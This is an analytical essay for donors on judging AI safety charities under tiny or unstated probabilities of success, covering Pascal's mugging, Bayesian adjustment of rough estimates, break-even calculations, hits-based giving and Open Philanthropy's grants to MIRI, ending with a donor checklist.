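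Some people who replied to Thornley defended the argument he had attacked. They said that those who cite the high risk of catastrophe are often discussing what governments should do, and that it is fairly safe to assume governments could reduce a large risk if they tried. Thornley accepted this, but thought the same assumption about an individual was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

Another reply is that if 10,000 people can clearly reduce the risk together, it would be absurd for each to refuse because one person's share is tiny. This is much the same as Yudkowsky's point about large programmes, and it seems right to me. But it applies only if the combined effort would achieve something substantial, which is what a sceptical donor doubts.

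Participants also disagreed about whether cancer research is a fair comparison. One pointed out that cancer researchers make several useful advances every year, so they can tell whether they are making progress, which is much harder in AI safety. Another thought that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it, and that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which ones.

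Yudkowsky's test and Thornley's serve different purposes. A donor can ask about the whole programme to find out whether the case for it depends entirely on enormous stakes, but needs the marginal effect to choose between two programmes that pass.

### Aircraft, votes and asteroids

People already go to a lot of trouble over very small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. An engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners nevertheless have more than one engine, and pilots practise for a failure in the simulator and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably come to no harm, but nobody considers the training a case of Pascal's mugging.

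Voting is similar. The chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with n voters is roughly k/n, where k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 20 million voters and k = 2, that is one in 10 million. If the better party would improve each of 20 million people's lives by an amount worth $100, the expected benefit of the vote is $2 billion divided by 10 million, or $200. That is a reasonable return on an hour's work, provided the voter has picked the right party.

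The post concludes that donors needn't worry about Pascal's mugging at probabilities of one in a million or higher. It responds to people who think a risk is only 1 in 1,000 and feel that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. A risk that small is a less promising target than one of 10%, but this is a reason to compare it with other targets, and it may still be the better choice.

Any threshold of this kind can give the wrong answer when someone divides an activity into smaller pieces. By the post's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of causing a serious injury. Someone who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look, and over 60 years of crossing one road a day would have about a 16% chance of being seriously hurt. The threshold has to apply to the habit of not looking, and for the same reason a donor should apply it to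 a programme rather than to each $1,000 gift.

These examples show that a small probability can deserve attention, but they do much less to answer the complaint that somebody made the number up. Engineers can base their estimates on records of millions of flights, whereas one commenter's estimate of the value of a year's work on AI safety depended on about five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 170. If all five numbers err in the same direction, it can be off by much more.

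### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that some donors make a mistake when they multiply several guesses together and give to whichever charity comes out highest. These donors know the result is rough, but they argue that they may as well use it because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought a very high estimate was more likely than a moderate one to be an error in the charity's favour.

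He illustrated the idea with a site that ranks beers. It scores every beer as though it started with ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars each. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88. The first beer scores lower because three reviews, even honest ones, are too few to show that it is exceptional.

For charities, the equivalent of the ten average reviews is a prior, meaning what the donor believed about projects of this kind before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is:

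adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose a donor expects projects to be worth about 1 unit per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a new project is worth 100, with an error of 10:

adjusted value = (1/1 + 100/100) / (1/1 + 1/100) = 2/1.01 ≈ 2

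The project looked 100 times as good as average, and after the adjustment it looks twice as good. The result depends heavily on how rough the estimate is:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

More evidence helps if it is independent. If 25 people separately estimated 100, each with an error of 10, their average would have an error of only 2, and the adjusted value would rise to about 21. This is why Karnofsky trusts a conclusion more when several unrelated lines of argument support it.

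The formula also gives the mugger's offer little value. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger claims a value of X with an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which falls as the claim grows, from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A donor who merely assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless would still value a claim of a million at 100, which is 0.01% of the amount claimed.

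Karnofsky didn't recommend that donors make these calculations, because he thought they could rarely put reasonable numbers on their priors and that intuition often takes in more information than a formula does. He admitted that relying on intuition can also be an excuse for believing what one wants to.

### How much depends on the prior

In the comments on the post, Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, agreed that estimates need adjusting. But he didn't think that the mugging followed a normal or log-normal distribution, so the formula was the wrong one for it. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters even for ordinary health charities. He started from a published estimate of about $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%.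 He then asked what a donor should expect from a typical charity in the field:

| Gap between the best and worst of the middle 95% of charities | Expected cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| 10 times | $260 |
| 100 times | $670 |
| 1,000 times | $1,700 |
| 10,000 times | $4,500 |

Two donors could therefore start from the same $100 estimate and reach answers that differ by a factor of 17, only because they disagree about how much charities vary.

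*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013) is the most detailed reply to Karnofsky. MIRI paid for the work and supervised it, so it is hardly neutral, but readers can check the mathematics. Kaas objected that the results in Karnofsky's examples depend on extremely confident priors. In the example with the estimate of 100, a donor with that prior would expect to see an estimate that high far less than once in a billion billion projects. A donor who did see one should start to doubt the prior.

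Normal priors have also failed in the past. Kaas quoted Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending in rich ones. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least four standard deviations above the mean is one in tens of thousands, and the chance of one at least seven above it is one in hundreds of billions. A donor with such a prior would have dismissed some of the world's best charities as statistical flukes.

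Kaas suggested assuming instead that a project either achieves what the estimate claims or achieves nothing. If the estimate of 100 has a 20% chance of being right, the project is worth 20, which is ten times what the normal formula gives. The donor then has to defend the 20%, but that figure is at least about the project.

The disagreement is about whether the probability of an impact falls faster than its size grows, which Karnofsky thought was the crucial question. If an impact ten times larger is about 32 times less likely, as in one of Kaas's examples, then larger impacts contribute less and less to the expected value, and the mugger's argument fails. The argument would work if an impact ten times larger were only five times less likely, because the largest imaginable impacts would then dominate every decision.

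In Kaas's example, one charity in a million is good enough to match the claims for work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A donor doesn't have to search through the whole million, because nearly all of them are obviously not candidates. Kaas compared this to meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against any particular stranger being that person may be billions to one, yet you are almost certain who it is within seconds. I find this comparison a little too generous, because people have had a lot of practice at recognising faces and soon find out when they are wrong. They have neither advantage when trying to recognise organisations that will prevent a catastrophe.

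Kaas also cited an estimate by Anna Salamon that AI risk research saves eight lives per dollar in expectation, counting only people alive today. The research would be a better choice than a charity that saves a life for $1,000 even if her estimate had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas thought the true figure was probably lower than hers, but not 10,000 times lower. A donor who accepted the argument only because of that 1 in 10,000 chance would be doing what Yudkowsky told people not to do.

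If an organisation has already lowered its estimate because such projects usually fail, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason will be too pessimistic. The donor should therefore ask which doubts the organisation has already factored in.

Even when two probabilities are both 50% after every adjustment, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* still recommends being more hesitant to act on the one with shakier reasoning behind it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* instead recommends discounting the estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then taking the result at face value. I think the second approach is cleaner in principle, but the first makes sense for a donor who could wait and learn more, or who doesn't trust anyone to have made the adjustment properly.

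The two sides were closer than the titles suggest. Karnofsky replied to Kaas that the adjustment was never meant to rule out all charities that work on existential risk. He thought it rules out a charity that has no strong argument for being able to make a difference and relies on the size of the stakes. Kaas agreed that an enormous number isn't enough by itself, and that a donor still has to investigate each organisation.

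### Every rule has a cost

Philosophers have not found a rule that rejects Pascal's mugging and still approves every sensible choice. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

Suppose you are certain to receive a prize, and someone offers to swap it for a 90% chance of a prize ten times as good. You accept, and they offer another trade that again multiplies the prize by ten and your chance of getting it by 0.9. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 44 of them your chance of winning is slightly less than 1%, and after 263 it is less than one in a trillion.

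If you accept every trade, you give up a certain prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that recommend this reckless. If you stop somewhere, you turn down a much better prize to avoid a small extra risk. A theory is timid if it lets you do this however good the prize becomes. You could also say that each trade is an improvement but the last prospect is no better than the first. That means denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

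The labels sound like names for faults, and in everyday life they often are. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, describes somebody who runs out of toilet paper because they won't go to the shops in case a car kills them on the way. Somebody at the other extreme borrows £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because their lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

One way to be timid is to cap how good an outcome can be. Suppose that no outcome can score more than 1, and that a future with 10 billion happy people scores 0.99. The mugger then can't promise enough to make up for the tiny probability that he will deliver. But a donor who used this scale would prefer a guaranteed 10 billion happy people to a 98% chance of any larger number, even one a trillion times larger.

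Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to answer the chain of trades this way, applying the discount twice. The road-crossing problem remains, because the answer can depend on how someone divides up the risk.

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a more promising compromise based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that you should choose such an option. Few gambles dominate their alternatives when considered alone, but a donor who cares about the total value of the world is also very uncertain about everything else in it. Tarsney shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, many gambles with a higher expected value do dominate. Those that depend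 on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs still don't, so the donor can take ordinary long shots and refuse Pascal's mugger.

Some people would rather give up having a single rule. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by arguing that people can do without formal decision theory, as humans did for most of their history. If it leads to paradoxes when the values are huge, they can set it aside without being irrational. But a donor who takes this view needs someone to decide when the theory has failed, and people will be tempted to say it has failed when they dislike its answer.

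### 1% and one in a trillion

When the chance of success is one in a trillion, the decision can depend on philosophical disputes about how to weigh tiny probabilities and huge payoffs. A donor who simply maximises expected value will give if the payoff is large enough, while one who puts a ceiling on value or ignores tiny probabilities will refuse. Evidence won't help much, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

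A donor whose chosen organisation really has a 1% chance of success can set aside most of the worries about small probabilities. That chance is ten times what Yudkowsky was willing to ignore and 10,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold. A single gift will raise the chance by far less than one percentage point, but that is normal when many donors share a cost. The donor still has to ask whether the programme might do harm, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

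An organisation's estimate of a 1% chance of success may be a guess. If the true figure is 0.1%, the grant is worth a tenth as much, and it may lose to a malaria charity even if the donor is willing to act on small probabilities. If the 1% has no evidence behind it, the true figure could be one in a million or lower, and the donor again has to decide whether to act on a tiny probability. The dispute between Karnofsky and Kaas is therefore the most relevant one for this donor, because it is about how far to believe the 1%.

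## Choosing what to fund without a stated probability

If an organisation won't give its chance of success, a donor can ask how much a grant would have to raise that chance to be worth making. The answer is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = effect of the best alternative / reduction in catastrophe risk if the project succeeds

Suppose a donor is considering a $1 million grant to an organisation that hasn't stated its chance of success. If the organisation reached its goal, the risk of catastrophe would fall by 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 in a million. The best alternative use of the money would cut the risk by 2 in a million. To match that, the grant has to raise the organisation's chance of success by 2/5,000, or 0.04 percentage points.

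The donor no longer needs an exact estimate, only a view on whether the true figure is higher or lower than 1 in 2,500. Few people have a feel for odds that small, so it helps to restate them for the whole programme. If the programme costs $10 million and every dollar counts equally, it needs at least a 0.4% chance of success. The donor can then ask whether at least one in 250 programmes of this kind works.

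It can also help to estimate how a grant would change the chance of an event that comes before success, such as outsiders using the organisation's work. FutureSearch's forecasts suggested that full funding would raise the chance of outsiders using a project's work by 3 to 31 percentage points. If $1 million raises the chance that a government uses the organisation's work by 20 percentage points, that use has to lead to success at least one time in 500 to justify the grant.

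The threshold depends heavily on what success would achieve:

| Reduction in catastrophe risk if the project succeeds | Increase in the chance of success that $1 million must buy |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.004 points (1 in 25,000) |
| 0.5 points | 0.04 points (1 in 2,500) |
| 0.05 points | 0.4 points (1 in 250) |
| 0.005 points | 4 points (1 in 25) |

If an enthusiast exaggerates the benefits of success tenfold, the probability of success needed to justify a grant appears ten times lower. Donors can protect themselves by recording how much they expect success to reduce risk before they calculate that probability.

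The threshold depends just as much on what the donor would otherwise fund. Suppose the alternative is a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000, so $1 million saves 200 people. Cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.5 percentage points saves 40 million of the 8 billion people alive today, on average. The threshold is then 1 in 200,000, which is 80 times lower than for a donor with a good AI safety alternative. Any chance of harm raises the threshold. If the grant also creates a 0.01% chance of increasing extinction risk by 0.5 points, the donor with the AI safety alternative needs it to raise the chance of success by 0.05 points instead of 0.04.

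A break-even calculation is most useful when the threshold is far outside the range of probabilities the donor finds believable. A donor who thinks the grant adds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 to the chance of success should give, and one who thinks it adds less than 1 in 10,000 should not. If the donor's range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the calculation alone isn't enough to decide.

### Ranking plans without numbers

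Yudkowsky's way of choosing what to fund doesn't require figures. In the 2013 thread, he asked whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, or a better plan that didn't rely on somebody else performing a miracle.

Yudkowsky thought people who work directly on the hardest part find opportunities that nobody could have foreseen. He imagined MIRI succeeding by an unexpected route, and Shulman pointing out that he had been right to criticise the original plan. Yudkowsky would reply that he would never have found that route if he had taken Shulman's advice and worked on something else. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from persistence, but people stuck on a hopeless approach could make the same argument.

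Shulman objected that it may be better to build the ability to work on a problem later than to attack it too early, as in his 1960 example. He noted that GiveWell, while working on global health, had gained influence much faster than the groups working on human extinction, and that it was now investigating global catastrophes. He therefore included GiveWell's charities and an investment fund among the alternatives to MIRI. Either might do more good than MIRI without attacking the hardest part of the problem.

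Yudkowsky's practice was more flexible than his test. He had favoured diverting some money from MIRI to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, until the Center was up and running. He expected it to become self-sustaining and to bring more resources to Friendly AI.

A ranking is enough to decide which of two AI safety plans should get a fixed sum today. Like log-odds, though, it can't show whether either plan is better than a malaria charity. It also can't show whether both plans do more harm than good.

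Knowing which plan is best today isn't enough to decide whether to give now or wait. Suppose $1 million would reduce the risk by 5 in a million through plan A, the best plan available today. Invested at 5% a year, the $1 million grows to about $1.63 million in ten years. If the best plan at that point reduces the risk by 4 in a million for each $1 million, waiting achieves a reduction of about 6.5 in a million, more than funding A now. But if there is a 30% chance that the money will come too late, the expected reduction from waiting falls to about 4.6 in a million, and funding A now is better. The donor therefore has to estimate the chance that the money will come too late.

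Waiting looks riskier now than it did in 2013. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 hiring post by a Coefficient Giving employee, reported that many people at leading AI companies expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two.

MIRI's current case for itself also rests on a ranking. It called its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more promising than any other plan it knew of. A donor who accepts this ranking should prefer MIRI to other AI safety groups with the same use for the money. However, a worldwide halt to advanced AI depends on governments doing something MIRI considers very unlikely, which looks a lot like relying on someone else's miracle under Yudkowsky's 2013 test.

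### Buying information with a small first grant

When the donor can't tell whether a project is above or below the break-even point, a small grant may be a cheap way to find out.

Suppose a project needs $1 million, and the donor thinks there is a 10% chance that its approach is sound. The full sum will reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 in a million if the approach is sound, and will achieve nothing otherwise, so the expected reduction is 1 in a million. The alternative achieves a reduction of 2 in a million, so the donor would turn the project down.

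But the organisation could spend the first $100,000 on a six-month trial, which a sound approach would pass 80% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. The chance of a pass is 17%, made up of 8% for a sound approach passing and 9% for an unsound one passing. After a pass, the chance that the approach is sound is 8/17, or about 47%. Spending the other $900,000 on it would then reduce the risk by about 4.7 in a million, compared with 1.8 from the alternative, so the donor continues. After a failed trial, the chance that the approach is sound is only about 2%, so the donor gives the $900,000 to the alternative.

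| Choice | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Fund the whole project now | 1 in a million |
| Give everything to the alternative | 2 in a million |
| Pay for the trial, then decide | 0.17 × 4.7 + 0.83 × 1.8 = 2.3 in a million |

The trial is worth funding because its result can change what the donor does next. In this example, it would be worth spending up to about $280,000 of the project's budget on it. The money would be wasted if unsound approaches passed the trial as often as sound ones. The donor and the organisation should also agree in writing before the trial what counts as a pass, because both will find it easy to call a disappointing result promising.

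This method works poorly for research that takes years to show results. In the discussion under Cotton-Barratt's *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Anna Salamon, then on MIRI's board, argued that AI safety had no agreed foundations yet, and that even good work might remain unclear to outsiders for years. She thought that researchers with secure funding might typically do more unproductive work, but that their best work would be more useful, and that most of the value comes from the best work.

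If she was right, a sound approach might pass the six-month trial only 20% of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that the approach is sound from 10% to just 18%. The remaining $900,000 would achieve almost exactly as much in the project as in the alternative, so the donor would have spent $100,000 to learn almost nothing.

### Paying for past results

A donor can rely less on forecasts by rewarding work that an organisation has already done. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recommends doing this to some extent. He writes about AI and has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) three times.

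Mowshowitz thinks people who have done exceptional work should get more money than their next project would justify by itself, and should not have to prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. Applying for grants takes time and pushes people towards work that is easy to explain. He particularly likes unconditional grants to individuals the donor already trusts.

He also warns against asking only what one more dollar would do. Suppose two organisations each have an excellent project and a mediocre one, and each can afford only one. The first pays for its excellent project and asks donors to fund the mediocre one. The second pays for its mediocre project and tells donors that the excellent one will close without their help. A donor who considers only the effect of this year's gift will choose the second organisation, and the first may use the same tactic next year.

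One of Mowshowitz's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and gave up what looked like most of his net worth to keep his right to criticise the company. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project later published *AI 2027*, a scenario that, according to Mowshowitz, the US vice president read. Mowshowitz saw a very strong case for rewarding what Kokotajlo had done, but said the project needed no money at the time. Much of the benefit of a gift would therefore come from encouraging others to take similar risks, which only works if they expect donors to reward them too.

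Mowshowitz discloses that he has a stake in this argument. Anonymous donors pay him to write, with no conditions attached, and his own research organisation is first on his list of places to give.

Somebody also has to pay for the attempt before anyone can reward the result. If a project costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of success, a backer who cares only about the average return needs the reward for success to be at least $20 million. Few charities can find such a backer. Donors will also tend to reward visible work, such as books and published theorems, over prevention that nobody can see.

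Past success is useful evidence only when the next project is similar. MIRI's record includes logical induction, a failed research programme and a bestselling book. A donor who wants more public communication should give the book the most weight, while one who wants mathematics should look at logical induction and the failed programme.

### Hits-based giving

A funder with enough money can make many grants and expect most of them to fail. In *Hits-based giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does.

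His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He thought philanthropists were well placed to back unproven ideas because they don't need to make a profit or persuade a wide audience. These examples show that big successes happen, but not how many grants fail for each one that succeeds.

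Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's staff would try to understand a field deeply, consider the best and worst plausible results of each grant, and find people with unusual ideas that other funders had missed. They would not insist on strong evidence, a high probability of success or the agreement of experts. He admitted that this approach risks both being overconfident and appearing so.

A funder that expects most of its grants to fail needs to say in advance what track record would count against its approach. In December 2016, Wildeford proposed a study of this question in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

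The number of hits is one test. If each grant has an independent 5% chance of being a hit, the chance of having none at all is:

- after 20 grants, 36%
- after 50 grants, 8%
- after 100 grants, 0.6%

A funder with no hits after 20 grants may just have been unlucky. After 100, it almost certainly overestimated its hit rate, unless it claimed a very low one. With a 1% hit rate, 100 grants would produce no hits 37% of the time.

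The successes also have to be large enough to make up for the failures. Suppose a safe alternative produces one unit of good per grant. If 5 grants in 100 succeed and the rest achieve nothing, the successes must average 20 units each to match it. A funder whose five successes average 8 units has produced 40 units of good, less than half of the 100 it could have produced with the safe alternative.

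Grants that rest on the same assumption can also fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the funder is right about how AI will develop. Each grant has a 10% chance of success if the funder is right and no chance otherwise. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that all 50 grants fail rises from 8% to about 50%. A funder can reduce this risk by backing people who disagree with each other.

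For work on catastrophic risk, the funder would have to choose an outcome it can check in place of a hit, such as a government or an AI company acting on a grantee's work, and then keep to that choice.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. MIRI (2016) announced the grant in September as the largest it had received. Open Philanthropy published an unusually long explanation of the grant because it and others had found MIRI hard to assess.

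Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers and results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped review them, and staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Most of the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the combined work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

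MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence against its research. But an organisation doing worthless research could dismiss any bad review with the same argument, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

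It gave the money for several other reasons. It wasn't sure its assessment was right, because few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most positive. It wanted more people working on AI risk, including some who doubted the standard approaches. Part of the grant was a reward for past results, since MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals years before most people took an interest, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. Another part was a thank-you for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

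Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, and saw a risk that this would happen again.

It considered amounts from nothing to $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire as fast as it could. It chose $500,000 because that amount best signalled its attitude, and did not calculate the figure from a probability of success. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that after two years it would probably need to see a better case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

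Cotton-Barratt, who developed the model of problems of unknown difficulty, gave his own money to MIRI that year. He called the graduate-student comparison "bemusingly unfair", because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it. Still, he wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda or anyone else's was the right one, and he wanted the field to pursue several. Other approaches had grown quickly and were mostly short of people, while MIRI had people but had missed its fundraising target. He therefore guessed that money was 5 to 20 times more useful relative to labour at MIRI than in other technical safety work.

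Open Philanthropy went on to give much more:

| Year | Grant | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 over one year | A long account of the reviews, the doubts and the reasons for giving |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive review of logical induction, and less concern that a large grant would look like an endorsement |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee chose the amount |
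| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee chose the amount |

The 2017 review came from a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its other advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That is close to the definition of a long shot, though "nontrivial" is no more precise than "medium".

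At the time, MIRI said that Open Philanthropy might increase its support if MIRI could use the money well and raise at least half of its funding elsewhere. MIRI (2020) reported that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for two years. The entrepreneur Ben Delo provided $1.46 million of the new grant.

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on the research directions it began in 2017, but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. The largest grant followed in April 2020. That December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach, which Soares said had largely failed.

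A funder of long shots expects failures, so one failed programme can't show that the grants were a mistake. The money may also have helped MIRI's later move into policy, because MIRI says support it received in 2020 and 2021 let it go six years without a fundraiser. But a funder that counts unforeseen benefits as a reason to give can defend almost any grant. In 2016, Open Philanthropy at least told other donors what would change its mind. It explained the $7.7 million grant, 15 times as large as the 2016 one, in a single paragraph, so an outsider can't tell how its committee weighed MIRI's disappointing results.

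### Following a larger funder

*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave to MIRI's 2025 appeal. The average gift was about $5,000, excluding matching money. It would make little sense for each donor to spend 100 hours reading the research, as Dewey did, and many small donors will therefore want to rely on a larger funder's judgement.

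The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress, argued in June 2025 that this judgement is less rigorous than donors might think. CAIP had applied to the major AI safety funders without success and had run out of money. He published the letters it received.

In its letter explaining the decision, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and said that money for lobbying was especially scarce. The letter included no scores or benchmarks, and the director thought it touched on at most three of Open Philanthropy's six published criteria. Longview Philanthropy wrote only that it had more promising options than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of SFF's advisers admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

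The director had run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points they would get for each result. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, while leaving them free to overrule the score if they explained why. One grantmaker worried that groups would chase points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The director replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

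He had lost his funding, so he was not a neutral critic, but he showed a draft to the five funders he was criticising and said that none of their corrections affected his main point. Some of the strongest evidence came from the funders. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 but had no written rules for what earned a point. Another manager had once suggested counting "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess.

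Awarding points would make a funder's reasons easier to examine, but it wouldn't supply the missing probability. A homelessness charity can count the people it houses, but the director acknowledged that AI policy work offers very little feedback of this kind. Most of the points would therefore have to go to milestones.

Karnofsky defended some informality in 2016. He feared that staff who had to justify every grant in public would avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. Open Philanthropy would share its main reasons, he wrote, but these wouldn't always convince a donor who didn't already trust it. This is a fair defence of incomplete explanations, but it means that small donors who follow Open Philanthropy are relying on trust.

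Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring post describes a process that depends even more on staff judgement. The organisation expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work that year from its main funder, Good Ventures. Its staff respond to proposals, renew and expand earlier grants, and increasingly choose a gap in the field and recruit someone to start an organisation to fill it. They had closed one open call for proposals to make time for this. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions a minimum expected return for grants but doesn't state it. It claims that the staff have more experience than any other AI safety funder and have access to private information about grantees. These are good reasons to follow them if their judgement is sound.

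In the comments, Scott Alexander asked why good organisations were still short of funds if Coefficient Giving had more money than it could investigate uses for. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million. The author replied that a group might want a wider range of funders, have uses for more money that were good but fell below the minimum return, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review it.

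A donor should therefore find out whether a large funder rejected an organisation or never considered it. Suppose 30 of 100 organisations are good. A funder examines half of the 100, chosen at random, and funds 80% of the good ones it examines and 20% of the others it examines. About 10% of the organisations it examined and rejected are good, compared with 30% of those it never examined. A donor who knows only that an organisation has no grant should put the chance that it is good at about 22%.

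A rejection or the end of a grant may have little to do with an organisation's merit. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the funder was leaving several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. An organisation in one of those areas could lose its funding even if its work was as good as before.

Mowshowitz advises donors to look for good work that they know about and big funders don't, because the most obvious opportunities probably already have money. He warns against leaving too many decisions to large institutions, though he considers organisations that pass donations on to others a reasonable choice for small donors who don't want to do much research. He says that during SFF's process he had too little time for serious investigations and had to use rules of thumb.

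### A checklist for donors

A donor facing an organisation that won't state its odds can take these steps in order:

1. Decide how much time the gift deserves. For $100, go straight to step 8.
2. Name the best alternative, including saving the money, and estimate what the same sum would achieve there.
3. Ask the organisation what it is trying to achieve, by when, and what it would do with the gift. Ask for its odds in private.
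4. Ask how the work could do harm. If the harm looks as likely and as large as the benefit, don't give.
5. Work out the break-even probability, and restate it as a chance for the whole programme.
6. Write down the lowest and highest chances that seem believable. If both are above the break-even figure, give. If both are below it, choose the alternative.
7. If the figure falls between them, look for a small first grant whose result would change the decision. If there isn't one, compare the organisation's past results with those of similar groups, and find out whether a large funder has examined it.
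8. If the answer is still unclear or would take too long to find, give through a funder with similar goals that explains at least some of its decisions.
9. Record the reasons for the choice, the date, and what would justify stopping or giving again.
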